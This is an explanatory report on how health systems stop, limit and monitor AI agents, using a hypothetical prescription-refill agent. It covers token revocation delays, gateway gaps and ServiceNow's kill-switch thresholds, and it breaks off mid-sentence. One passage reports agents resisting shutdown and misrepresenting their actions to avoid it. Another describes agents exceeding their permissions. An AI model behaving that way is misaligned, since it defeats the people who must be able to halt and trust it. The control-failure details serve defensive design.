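# Kill switches and staged enablement for AI agents in healthcare

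## What do AI agents do in clinical systems, and what does it mean to stop one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take steps in other systems as well as produce text. Health systems mostly use agents for office work, such as sorting IT tickets and rescheduling appointments, but some now let them work inside patients' records. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the model that ends an agent's ability to act, altogether or for one class of actions. Staged enablement means granting an agent its permissions in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. Both address the risk that an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks its work.

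### How an agent acts

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Halamka and Cerrato explain in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare* that agents differ because they act on those outputs. The surrounding software gives the model a list of operations, the model's output names one, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. Each such request to another system is a tool call. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or something outside interrupts it.

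*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a July 2026 viewpoint article by Dinc and Ardic, gives the example of an agent asked to optimize a patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment). The agent can retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring program. Older decision-support software typically did one of these things and left the rest to the clinician.

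Many of an agent's tool calls go to the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patients' charts, messages and orders (instructions for drugs, tests or procedures). Epic has 43.7% of the American market for EHRs in acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), so its design choices largely determine what agents can do in the hospitals that use its EHR.

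A hypothetical refill agent at a large clinic handles 200 prescription-renewal requests in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour. When a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, the agent makes three tool calls to fetch the medication list, the latest potassium and kidney results, and the date of the last visit. If the request meets the clinic's rules, the agent records the renewal in the chart and sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy. If not, it passes the request to a nurse. An approved renewal takes about five tool calls, and only the last two change anything outside the agent.

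### Levels of permission

The clinic controls the five calls through the credentials it issues to the agent, so it can allow them one at a time, roughly in this order: reading the chart, drafting something for a person to sign, writing to the chart, messaging a patient, and sending an order. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of an online book for leaders of academic medical centers, advises on which kinds of action need a kill switch. The table applies that advice to these five levels of access.

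| Permission | What the refill agent could do with it | Kill switch, in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch the medication list and lab results | Not required |
| Draft | Prepare a renewal for a clinician to sign | Recommended (for drafted patient messages) |
| Write to the chart | Update the medication list | Required |
| Message a patient | Tell the patient that the renewal is on its way | No entry for messages sent without review |
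| Send an order | Transmit the prescription to the pharmacy | Required |

The chapter calls its tiers illustrative, and they are recommendations rather than test results. It also warns against treating them as a simple scale of danger. An agent that submits prior authorizations (requests for an insurer to approve a treatment before it pays) never touches the medication list, yet its errors reach another organization's system before anyone at the hospital sees them. The chapter therefore emphasizes the delay between an action and its discovery. If staff notice a fault in the refill agent after three hours, the agent has already handled 75 requests.

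The advice on reading seems too permissive. An agent that opens the wrong charts has breached patients' privacy even if it changes nothing, and a bad read can lead to a bad order. The chapter itself lists acting on stale data among the ways agents fail. If a doctor stops a patient's lisinopril at 10:00 and the refill agent is working from a 9:00 copy of the chart, it will renew a drug the patient should no longer take. Agents can also go beyond what their permissions were meant to allow. In the chapter's example, an agent authorized to route messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested.

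For medication changes and orders, the chapter calls for a person to approve every action. By that standard, the refill agent should never send a renewal without approval. But approval is a weaker protection than it sounds, because a clinician who clicks "approve" in under five seconds is reviewing the action in name only. Drawing on research into automation bias, the chapter also predicts that someone who has approved 200 recommendations without incident, which is one day's work for the refill agent, will check the 201st less carefully.

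Others want agents to become more autonomous. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, sorts clinical AI into four levels: assistive, semi-autonomous, supervised autonomy and fully autonomous. Its *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) places most products on sale at the first two levels and argues that the technology's full value depends on reaching the other two. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) calls autonomy "a dial, not a switch" and says it should be adjusted with care.

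### What is running in 2026

Most AI agents now used in American health systems do administrative work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* describes several at Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City. One agent triaged more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months, and other agents there cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. In the same article, Mass General Brigham's chief information officer said her organization had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

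Some health systems let agents contact patients. *Emory's AI chief ready for agents*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses them to remind people to fill their prescriptions after discharge and to alert staff when a home blood-pressure reading falls outside the safe range. WakeMed, in Raleigh, had always kept a human between its AI and the patient when its chief medical information officer commented in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*

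Epic groups its own agents under three names. MedCity News (2026) reported in March that Penny handles billing and related revenue tasks, Art helps clinicians to document and code, and Emmie helps patients with scheduling, visit preparation and lab results. Epic had just announced Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop platform on which health systems can build their own agents. Fierce Healthcare reported that by August Epic was offering 120 AI features, and more than 300 organizations were using Art's chart summaries. Much of this work is reading and drafting. Becker's Hospital Review's *A 'blistering' pace* (2026) reports that Epic's Ergo Visit, live at Ochsner Health in New Orleans, goes as far as drafting orders during the appointment.

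It is less clear how soon many hospitals will be building agents. Becker's Hospital Review wrote in August that health systems still needed Epic's staff to use Agent Factory but could work alone from October. Fierce Healthcare reported that the platform would be widely available in 2027. Both can be true if the platform opens only to early adopters in October.

The boldest claim about clinical use comes from Epic, the vendor. *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) announces that Advocate Health has "autonomous agents" in live use for inpatient pharmacy and for preparing infusion patients' charts. Epic doesn't specify in the one-paragraph announcement what these agents may write or send, so "autonomous" could mean that they assemble a summary unprompted or that they alter a record. The reported time saving also needs care, because Epic credits ECU Health's summaries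 for discharge rounds with saving about 20 hours a week, while Fierce Healthcare, also relying on Epic, attributes the same saving to an agent that summarizes transfer requests.

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues concluded in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (January 2026) that healthcare agents worked under near-total human oversight, because safety, regulation and liability ruled out autonomous clinical reasoning where the stakes were high. Three months later, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* described agents in production that submit prior authorizations without a manual trigger, and inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since much of what agents do unsupervised is paperwork, but replies to patients are harder to reconcile because they can contain clinical advice.

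UCHealth, based in Aurora, Colorado, uses AI agents for administrative documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, but gives them no access to ordering. Its chief medical and innovation officer, Richard Zane, described these limits in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a Becker's Hospital Review article that the blog Awesome Capital reposted on April 3. UCHealth keeps full audit logs, real-time performance dashboards and an immediate kill switch. Agents can start in what Zane called a "shadow-like mode", close to what other hospitals call a silent trial, and gain autonomy only once they have proved accurate. On the clinical side, AI can prepare an order, but a clinician must click to accept it. Zane attributed that limit to regulation, liability and culture, and said that the models could already do more.

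This is an executive's description of his own organization's policy. He did not explain how the switch works, how quickly "immediate" is, or whether UCHealth has ever had to use it. Other leaders in the same article set different limits. Yale New Haven Health will let an agent in operations or administration act alone, with periodic audits, once it exceeds benchmark thresholds, but requires a human in the loop for all clinical decision support. Hoag Health System, in California, had deployed no agents, and its chief digital officer said she would be skeptical of anyone claiming full deployment, because the infrastructure to oversee it does not broadly exist.

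### What counts as a stop

Suppose a laboratory changes the format of its potassium results, and the refill agent begins to treat dangerously high values as normal. Lisinopril can raise potassium further, so renewing it for patients with these values could harm them.

If the clinic still has doctors sign each renewal, one of them may spot the problem and reject the renewal. This override protects one patient but leaves the fault in place for the agent's next request. If the agent sends renewals on its own, no doctor has the chance to reject them first.

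A guardrail is an automatic check on a single input, output or action. The agent stays on even when a guardrail blocks something. The clinic might have a rule that blocks any lisinopril renewal when potassium is above a set value. That rule would work here only if it read the new format correctly, and it would not catch a fault that nobody had foreseen.

The kill switch takes away the agent's ability to act. The clinic can shut off all of the agent's actions, or it can block only the transmission of prescriptions and let the agent keep reading charts and drafting renewals for staff to sign. A partial shutdown keeps some of the benefit, provided the staff know that the drafts are now suspect. Neither option recalls the prescriptions that pharmacies already have. New requests also keep arriving at 25 an hour, so someone has to take over the work.

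A kill switch can work automatically as well as by hand. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* compares it to an aircraft's autopilot, which disengages by itself when the plane leaves its permitted range of flight and which the pilot can also disconnect. The automatic version, which the chapter calls a circuit breaker, pauses the agent and alerts a supervisor when the record of recent actions looks abnormal. The chapter also says that hospitals must test the mechanism before deployment. Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Parkview Health in Indiana and others now plan the mechanism before deployment.

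Permanent retirement is a different decision, in which the clinic concludes that it no longer wants the agent, withdraws its credentials for good, ends the contract and reassigns the work. An agent stopped with a kill switch can be turned back on after a repair. Staff training should explain this difference, because people who believe that pressing the switch ends the whole project will probably press it late.

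### Who can stop an agent

The clinician, the health system, the software vendor and the supplier of the language model could each stop the refill agent. Their practical ability to do so varies a good deal and is separate from their legal duties.

Clinicians are closest to the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, in remarks that the American Medical Association (AMA) published, imagined himself in an operating room where an algorithm controls a patient's ventilator, and said he would need to know how to hit the "off" switch. A doctor can see what is going wrong with a ventilator, but errors in renewals are harder to notice. If the clinic has 20 doctors and the agent gets one request in 50 wrong, it makes four errors a day, and at least 16 of the doctors see none of them. Any one doctor has little reason to suspect a pattern and may be unable to stop the agent for colleagues' patients.

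The health system can see the pattern if someone reads the logs. It also issues the agent's credentials, so it can cut off the agent's access to the EHR without waiting for the vendor. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for each institution to name in advance who may pause an agent and who may resume it. It is easy to forget to name who may resume the agent until a vendor reports that a fault is fixed and someone has to decide whether to trust that report.

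The vendor can stop the agent at every customer at once. It may also learn of a fault from one hospital before the others know. Most commercial vendors have a way to pause their products, according to the chapter, but hospitals typically lack a plan for when and how to use it. Where the EHR company also supplies the agent, as Epic does, one vendor controls both the agent and the system it acts on.

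The model supplier is furthest from the patient. It can stop a refill agent by refusing the vendor's requests or withdrawing the model version the agent uses, and it may do so for reasons unrelated to the clinic. This method is crude because it can also halt other products that depend on the same model, and the supplier will often not know which requests concern prescriptions. The clinic also cannot control the timing. If the model becomes unavailable after the agent has recorded a renewal but before it has sent the prescription, the chart will show a renewal that the pharmacy never received.

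## How is a kill switch built so that the agent really stops?

The refill agent runs across several systems. Its software runs as a process on one computer and takes its work from a queue that may be on another. It calls a language model on the supplier's servers and signs in to the EHR with credentials from the clinic. Blocking the agent at any one of these points can leave the others working, so a reliable kill switch has to act at several of them.

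The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models and agents took unsanctioned actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's advice that organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an autonomous agent immediately. Stopping the AI process may not achieve that, so the NCSC also recommends controls that cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The NCSC wrote it for organizations that give agents a lot of autonomy, not for hospitals in particular, so the clinical details below are worked out for the refill agent.

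### Six places to stop the refill agent

The obvious first step is to kill the process, the running program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. That ends the cycle, but a prescription sent a second earlier still reaches the pharmacy. Many servers also run software that restarts crashed programs, and it will restart the agent too unless the kill switch disables that software. The agent may also have started sub-agents, each of which may need its own stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, warns that operators don't always see the sub-agents that agents create.

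Requests reach the agent through a queue, and a schedule may also start it, say at 7:00 every morning to look for prescriptions that are about to run out. If the clinic kills the process but leaves the queue running, requests pile up at 25 an hour. After a three-hour stop, the agent would restart with 75 requests waiting and might process them before anyone had checked the repair. Deleting the queue would lose those patients' requests, so the clinic should redirect it to the staff who take over. If the clinic stops only the queue, the agent still finishes whatever it has already picked up. Prescriptions that the pharmacy network has not yet accepted may also be waiting in an outgoing queue, and they will go out even after the agent has stopped unless someone freezes them.

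The gateway is a checkpoint outside the model through which every tool call must pass. An operator can set it to reject some or all of the refill agent's calls, starting with the next one, which makes it the best place for a quick or partial stop. The agent's process keeps running, though, so the agent may retry the blocked call repeatedly or try to finish the task another way, such as by messaging the patient. The gateway also can't block traffic that bypasses it. If a developer gave the agent a direct connection to the pharmacy network for testing and nobody removed it, the agent can still use it.

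Withdrawing the agent's credentials closes many of these side routes, because the system at the other end then rejects the agent by any route. But each system has its own credentials, so the refill agent could lose access to the EHR and still text patients through a messaging service that uses a separate key. According to Turner, the NCSC's list of what to track includes API keys (secrets that identify a program), OAuth grants, SSH keys and sessions that are already signed in. A clinic needs to have listed its own before an incident. Withdrawn credentials can also keep working for a while, which makes this the hardest of the six stops to time.

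Cutting the agent's network connection blocks calls to every system at once, including any that staff forgot to list. This is easier if the clinic already denies connections by default and allows only those the agent needs, as the NCSC recommends. However, the agent's process keeps running on its own machine and may pick up where it left off when the connection returns. The cut can also block traffic that staff want, such as log entries showing what the agent did last. If the vendor hosts the agent in its own data center, the clinic can block only the agent's connections to the clinic's systems, and the agent might still be able to reach the pharmacy network.

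The last place to cut off the agent is the model endpoint, the address where the software sends text for the model. Blocking it means the model can't make new decisions for the agent, but tool calls the model has already requested can still run, and so can any steps the developers wrote as ordinary code. If the vendor has set up a second model as a backup, the software may switch to it.

These gaps suggest that the clinic should close the gateway first, since that takes effect at the next call and leaves a record of what the agent then tries to do. Next, it should withdraw the credentials and freeze the outgoing queue, then kill the process and whatever restarts it. It can then cut network and model access if the logs still show activity or if staff suspect an intruder. One button should start the whole sequence so that nobody has to remember it during an incident.

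### Why the switch sits outside the model

Telling the agent to stop is simple but may not work, because the model processes the instruction as more text alongside the chart, the patient's message and everything else. On a long task, the software may compress earlier text to save space, and Turner reports the NCSC's concern that this could remove important constraints. The agency advises organizations to repeat critical instructions but not to rely on prompting alone.

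A model's failure can also impair its judgment of its own work. An agent that misreads a dangerous potassium value as normal has no reason to stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. A shutdown would interfere with that goal just as a reboot does, so the agent could resist it without any desire to survive. In tests, models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, and the Centre warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

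The agent should have no control over the kill switch. The Centre and its partners recommend constraints that an agent cannot override. They also advise organizations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs, which staff will use to check that the stop worked. The NCSC suggests that the agent never hold the credential at all. Instead, a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the EHR, can add the credential to each request. The clinic can then withdraw the credential at the proxy without worrying that the agent kept a copy.

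The kill switch should not share the agent's machine or sign-in account, because a fault that requires stopping the agent could then disable the switch too.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Programs commonly connect to an EHR through SMART on FHIR, a pair of HL7 standards. FHIR sets the format of the health data, and SMART defines how a program gets permission to use it. The EHR's authorization server gives the program an access token, a string of characters that the program attaches to every request. The EHR accepts requests that carry a valid token. How quickly a program loses access after a revocation therefore depends on how long tokens last and what the EHR checks when it receives one.

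HL7's *App Launch*, the part of SMART for apps that a clinician or patient opens, recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour. An app may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The refill agent is more like the programs in HL7's *Backend Services*, which work autonomously or semi-autonomously with access approved in advance. For server-to-server connections like these, a comment in HL7's issue tracker quotes tighter limits from version 2.0.0 of the standard, with a token lifetime that "should not exceed 300" seconds and no refresh tokens.

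Those figures only limit how long an agent can keep using a token it already has. HL7 leaves it to the EHR to decide how to validate tokens, and the two common designs behave very differently in an emergency. In one, the token carries its own signed permissions and expiry time. The EHR can check the signature without contacting the authorization server, so it may go on accepting a revoked token until the expiry time. In the other, the EHR looks up the token's status for each request and rejects it as soon as the clinic has revoked it. For an agent that handles 25 requests an hour and approves them all, the difference looks like this:

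| Token lifetime and check | Longest delay after revocation | Further renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, checked only for signature and expiry | 60 minutes | About 25 |
| 5 minutes, checked only for signature and expiry | 5 minutes | About 2 |
| Any lifetime, with a status check at every call | The time to finish a call in progress | Almost none |

This is the worst case, in which the agent got its token just before the stop. If the clinic revokes a 60-minute token at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average, which allows 12 or 13 renewals. But the table assumes that the agent can work no faster than requests arrive. If the agent starts on Monday morning with 60 requests waiting and needs 20 seconds for each, it could send 15 renewals in five minutes and all 60 in twenty. A gateway limit of 30 renewals an hour would allow only two or three in five minutes.

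A short token lifetime also doesn't help if the agent can get another token. HL7's technical documentation lists "client_credentials" as the method for backend services, which means that the program signs in as itself, not on behalf of a person. If the clinic revokes the current token but leaves the agent's registration active, the agent can immediately request a new token. The clinic also has to disable the registration or the agent's key.

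Software developers have not always agreed on what revocation covers. In *Launch Standalone* (2021), a discussion on a FHIR developers' forum, Josh Mandel told an implementer that after revocation "the refresh token and perhaps the access token" would stop working, which meant that an access token already issued might still work. A month later, in *TR-02 Access Token Revocation Question*, Randall (2021) wrote that his team was surprised to find a test of whether patients could revoke an access token, separate from the test for refresh tokens. A stricter German specification, gematik's *Health Device Data Transfer*, requires the server to invalidate the refresh token, every access token issued under the same grant, and the grant itself. It covers data from patients' devices, not hospital agents, but a clinic could copy that wording into a contract.

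American certification rules give the clinic limited help. *Standardized API for patient and population services* (2025), a federal criterion for health software, requires the server to revoke an app's access within one hour of a patient's request. That deadline does not cover a hospital's request to stop a faulty agent, and an hour is the slowest case in the table. The criterion also requires servers to be able to validate tokens they have issued, a function called token introspection. Certified systems should therefore be able to check a token at every call, but the EHR or the gateway may not do so.

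The gateway can also introduce this delay. If it checks the agent's permissions once at startup and stores the answer, revoking them later has no effect until the agent restarts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes how an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision, and it recommends checking identity and authorization centrally at each request. Hospitals should ask vendors when the gateway checks permissions and then time how long a revocation takes to work, because an administrator's screen may show "access revoked" while the old token still works.

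Noticing the fault will often take longer than stopping the agent. At the agent's ordinary pace, the slowest token allows at most 25 more renewals, far fewer than the agent completes during a three-hour delay before anyone spots the error. Fast revocation helps most when an automatic monitor catches the problem within minutes.

### How much to stop

The clinic can stop one class of actions, one agent or all of its agents. The smallest stop that contains the fault is usually best, but it's easy to block the wrong set of actions. For example, a stop on sending prescriptions also needs to stop the agent from recording them. If the gateway blocks only the sending, the chart fills up with renewals that no pharmacy has received, and a doctor who reads it will think the patient has the drug.

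A clinic can stop one agent without stopping others only if each agent has its own identity. If the refill and appointment agents share an account, disabling one disables both, so staff may hesitate to press the switch. The NCSC and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommend a separate identity for each agent. The Australian centre also recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Otherwise, a fleet-wide stop might miss an unlisted agent from a forgotten pilot.

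A fleet-wide stop makes sense when the fault is in something the agents share, such as a model update, the gateway or a stolen key. It may also be the right first step when nobody yet knows where the fault is. Agents often depend on one another, so stopping one can leave another working from the stopped agent's last output. For example, if the agent that handles renewals is stopped, an outreach agent that uses the medication list to decide whom to remind could tell patients to collect renewals that never went out.

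A control can also intervene without stopping the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that a control with only "allow" and "deny" is too blunt for agents and proposes six interventions. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action fits the agent's authority and what it has already done in the session, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. The table applies the six interventions to the refill agent.

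| Intervention | Effect | Possible use with the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent where it is | All renewals wait while a nurse checks the potassium results |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person | A doctor decides on a patient whose potassium is near the limit |
| Narrow | Removes some of the agent's permissions | The agent can read and draft but can't write or send |
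| Modify | Changes the details of a call | A 90-day supply becomes a 30-day supply |
| Defer | Waits for a condition | The renewal waits for a new blood test |
| Rollback | Reverses an action that has taken effect | The software reverses the chart entry, and staff deal with any prescription already sent |

Only pausing and narrowing closely resemble a kill switch. They are also the easiest to justify in a clinic, since they take power away from the agent and leave decisions to people. Modifying a call is harder to justify because changing a prescription from 90 days to 30, for example, is itself a prescribing decision. If the software's rule for making that change is wrong, it will repeat the error as consistently as the agent would.

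The design has an advantage over checks that treat each call separately because it keeps track of the session. An agent that has read confidential material can lose the right to send messages outside the organization for the rest of that session, even if it could normally send them. Tallam reports that a reference implementation of the policy software's core reaches a decision in single-digit microseconds, which suggests that the decision itself need not slow the agent down. The design has yet to be fully tested with a live agent. The paper uses healthcare as a worked example, but no one has tried the design there.

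### When off is not safe

Someone has to decide in advance what happens when a control breaks. If the refill agent's gateway can't reach the server that holds its rules, it can either block every call until the server returns (failing closed) or let the calls through unchecked (failing open). Tallam chooses to fail closed, so an action proceeds only if every plane involved confirms that it has carried out its part of the decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

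Failing closed is clearly right for the refill agent, because a wrong renewal can hurt someone and most requests can wait for a nurse. A patient who takes their last insulin dose tonight may not be able to wait, so the clinic needs a way to pick out urgent requests while the agent is off. Failing open would keep that patient supplied, but it would also remove every check when something has already gone wrong.

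Other agents are harder to stop safely. If the gateway fails closed for an agent that alerts staff to out-of-range home blood-pressure readings, the alerts stop, and a nurse watching the screen cannot tell whether the agent is off or the patients are all healthy. The system therefore has to notify staff that the agent is off, and a simple rule that forwards every out-of-range reading might be enough until the agent is running again.

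The problem is most serious in a closed-loop medical device, which measures something in the patient's body and adjusts treatment in response. Cutting power to a ventilator whose algorithm has failed would leave the patient without breathing support. The safe state is more likely to be a fixed setting with an alarm and a clinician at the bedside, and that setting is safe only while the patient's condition holds steady. The operator should be able to turn off the algorithm while the treatment continues. The same question applies to any agent whose work a patient depends on from minute to minute.

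This also shows the limits of applying cyber security advice to healthcare. The Centre and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, where stopping does little harm. By that standard, a hospital should not run an agent that sends prescriptions. A hospital that does so accepts a risk outside the advice and can't assume that the advice on stopping is sufficient. It should write down the safe state for each class of action, such as rejecting a new prescription, forwarding an unread alert, or holding a ventilator at its last safe setting. The agencies also recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail, and that fits clinical work better than a single rule for everything.

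### A simulated estimate of the benefit

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much controls of this kind would help. Its framework, Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), has five layers, including a registry that names an owner for every agent, automatic policy enforcement with kill-switch triggers, and a retirement process that revokes an agent's credentials. The simulation covered small, medium and large healthcare organizations over six monthly steps, with incidents occurring at random. Simulated organizations using UALM had 56–63% fewer incidents than those with no governance.

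The organizations were synthetic, and the researchers assumed all the event probabilities, detection rates and adoption curves, so the simulation shows what would happen if controls caught problems as often as they supposed. The reduction was still 56–63% when they varied the assumptions, but that doesn't show that any of the values they tried match a real hospital. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the kill switch, which is one part of one layer.

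The comparison with other forms of governance is weaker still. UALM did far better than a simplified version of the risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its largest advantage was in revoking credentials, where the two averages were about six standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* = 6.06). Real organizations rarely differ by that much. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of the rival approaches did not explicitly include lifecycle automation, policy enforcement or protection of patient data. UALM was therefore bound to do well on measures of those things.

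When the simulated organizations stalled in adopting the framework, about 80% of the benefit disappeared. This result also depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the mechanism is believable. If nobody updates the registry, it stops matching the agents in use, and a switch that worked in January may miss a connection added in June.

### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill is a planned test in which staff switch off a working agent and check that it has stopped. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organizations regularly test their procedures for containing and recovering from a compromised agent. It does not set out a drill for a clinic, but a clinic can build most of one from the six stopping points.

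The clinic could first test the switch on a weekday morning, with extra staff ready to take over the agent's requests. The person who presses it should be someone on the ordinary rota who would hold the switch in a real incident, since an engineer who built it will find the button faster than a nurse who last saw it in training. That person notes the time of the press. The team then checks the EHR's and pharmacy network's own records, not the agent's, for the last call either system accepted. The stopping time is the interval between the press and that last call.

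A lack of activity after the kill switch is used is weak evidence that the agent has stopped. At 25 requests an hour, about two arrive in an average five minutes, and if requests arrive at random, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that none does. An agent that was still running would then look as though it had stopped. The drill needs its own test requests, such as one for a fictitious patient every ten seconds, and a test pharmacy to receive any prescriptions so that no real ones go out.

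The team should also try to defeat the stop:

- Send a request with the old access token, then use the agent's key to ask for a new one.
- Restart the agent's computer and see whether the agent comes back with it.
- Disconnect the gateway from its rules and check that it fails closed.
- Look for messages that left through any service with a separate key.
- Stop only the renewals, and confirm that the chart and the pharmacy still agree.

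A clinic might set a limit of one minute between pressing the button and the last accepted renewal. If the drill shows four minutes, the likely cause is that the EHR checks only whether the agent's token has expired, and the clinic can report the measured delay to the vendor. It should repeat the drill whenever the vendor changes the agent, the gateway or the way the agent signs in. The NCSC suggests running early experiments with autonomous agents during office hours, which also suits the first drill. If the agent works at night or on weekends, a later drill should take place then, because the person who knows the switch best is least likely to be on site.

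## How do monitor-only, warning and enforcing modes differ?

"Monitoring only" can describe two different situations. In a silent trial, the refill agent runs on live requests, but the software hides its decisions from staff and sends nothing to the pharmacy, so nurses and doctors handle renewals as before. In monitor-only mode, the agent renews prescriptions for real patients, and the control monitoring it only keeps a record. If the agent approves lisinopril for someone with dangerously high potassium, researchers in a silent trial can count the error without a prescription being sent, while monitor-only mode logs the approval and lets the prescription go through.

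Hospitals are used to monitor-only modes that don't affect care. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which concerned drugs that patients were taking during acute kidney injury, the EHR logged an alert for each patient in the control group without showing it to clinicians. Because the alert was the whole intervention, hiding it left care unchanged. An agent, however, can keep acting while alerts about it are hidden. A manager who hears that an agent is "in monitoring" should ask whether its prescriptions are reaching the pharmacy.

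| Setting | Does the agent act on real patients? | What happens when it breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | No | Researchers can count the error, and the patient's care doesn't change |
| Monitor-only mode | Yes | The action goes ahead, and the control records the breach |
| Warn mode | Yes | The action goes ahead, and the control also alerts a responsible person |
| Enforcing mode | Yes | The control blocks the action or disables the agent |

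Warn mode resembles what clinicians call a soft stop. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes soft stops as messages that a user usually only has to acknowledge before continuing, while a hard stop prevents the order unless the user takes a significant further step, such as consulting a pharmacist. Warn mode is weaker than a soft stop because the alert goes to somebody else while the agent carries on, whereas a soft stop reaches the doctor before the order goes out.

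Even alerts that interrupt a doctor often fail to change the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts. An email that arrives after the agent has sent the prescription will probably be less effective.

### ServiceNow's kill switch

ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organizations, has published details of a kill switch with warning and enforcing modes but no true monitor-only mode. The kill switch applies to triggers, the rules that start an agent when a record such as an IT incident meets certain conditions. A badly written trigger can start the agent on the same record repeatedly. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, updated in June 2026, explains how the software looks for that pattern.

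By default, a record is in breach if the trigger fires on it five times in 24 hours. The trigger counts as runaway once 25 different records are in breach, and the switch can act after three consecutive days of this. A job that runs once a day reads the log and does the counting. What it does next depends on the mode:

- In "off", ServiceNow still records each firing, but the job doesn't look for breaches.
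- In "warn_only", the job sends an email on each day of the pattern and never disables the trigger.
- In "enforce", it sends the same emails on the first two days, then sends a final one on the third day and disables the trigger.

ServiceNow ships the feature in warn_only, so the kill switch can't stop anything unless the customer changes that setting. Warning emails go to the people who created the trigger and the associated agents or workflows, with subject lines that escalate from "Action Recommended" to "Action Required" to "Trigger inactive". ServiceNow lists the last one for both modes. If warn_only does use it, recipients will read that the trigger is off while it is still running.

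Even in enforce mode, the switch stops a trigger only after at least 375 firings (five a day on each of 25 records for three days). Some of ServiceNow's wording implies that a record has to exceed five firings, which would raise the minimum to 450, and the trigger can keep firing until the daily job next runs. The switch disables the trigger, so another trigger could presumably still start the same agent. If the owner turns the trigger back on, the count returns to Day 1, and without a repair at least another 375 firings can follow.

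These numbers make more sense given that the purpose is to save money. ServiceNow charges for agents in units called assists, and it describes the problem as charges for activity of no value to the customer. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains in a community post that one agent run with up to four tools costs 25 assists, so 375 runs cost at least 9,375. A customer can tolerate three days of such charges, and stopping a useful trigger by mistake might cost more.

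The refill agent handles 600 requests in three working days. The switch would also never detect the potassium fault, because each patient's request starts the agent once, so no record would reach five firings however many bad renewals went out. To trip the switch, the agent would have to use 125 of its 200 daily runs on 25 patients, and by the third day it could have sent each of them 15 renewals.

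Customers can change every threshold, but the documented job runs only once a day. Chen also lists faster limits, including a default cap of five updates to the same record in 15 minutes. That is closer to the speed a clinic needs, but it counts repeated updates, not mistakes. ServiceNow promotes a broader kill switch in its AI Control Tower, which is meant to shut down AI processes, including those on other companies' platforms. Techzine called that plan ambitious and technically very challenging.

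### Checking before or after the action

ServiceNow's job reads a log of what has already happened. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this retrospective checking, in contrast to prospective checking, which intercepts each action before it runs. A retrospective check can raise an alarm or stop the next action, as ServiceNow's enforce mode does, but it can't prevent an action already in the log.

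The timing of a check is a separate choice from its mode. A gateway can check every renewal in advance and still let them all through, which is monitor-only mode with a prospective check. But a control that works only from logs cannot block an action, because the action has already happened. When a vendor hosts the agent, the hospital may get only logs. Kaptein and colleagues accept retrospective checking as a fallback in that case, but the hospital should find out before it signs the contract, because with only logs it won't be able to turn on blocking later.

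In their definition, a rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far in the task, the action it proposes, and any relevant facts about other agents. It returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action breaks the rule. An ordinary access permission uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it either allows the refill agent to send prescriptions or doesn't. Including the earlier steps is useful because a rule can then allow a lisinopril renewal only if the agent has fetched a recent potassium result during the same task.

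If several rules apply, the control combines their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

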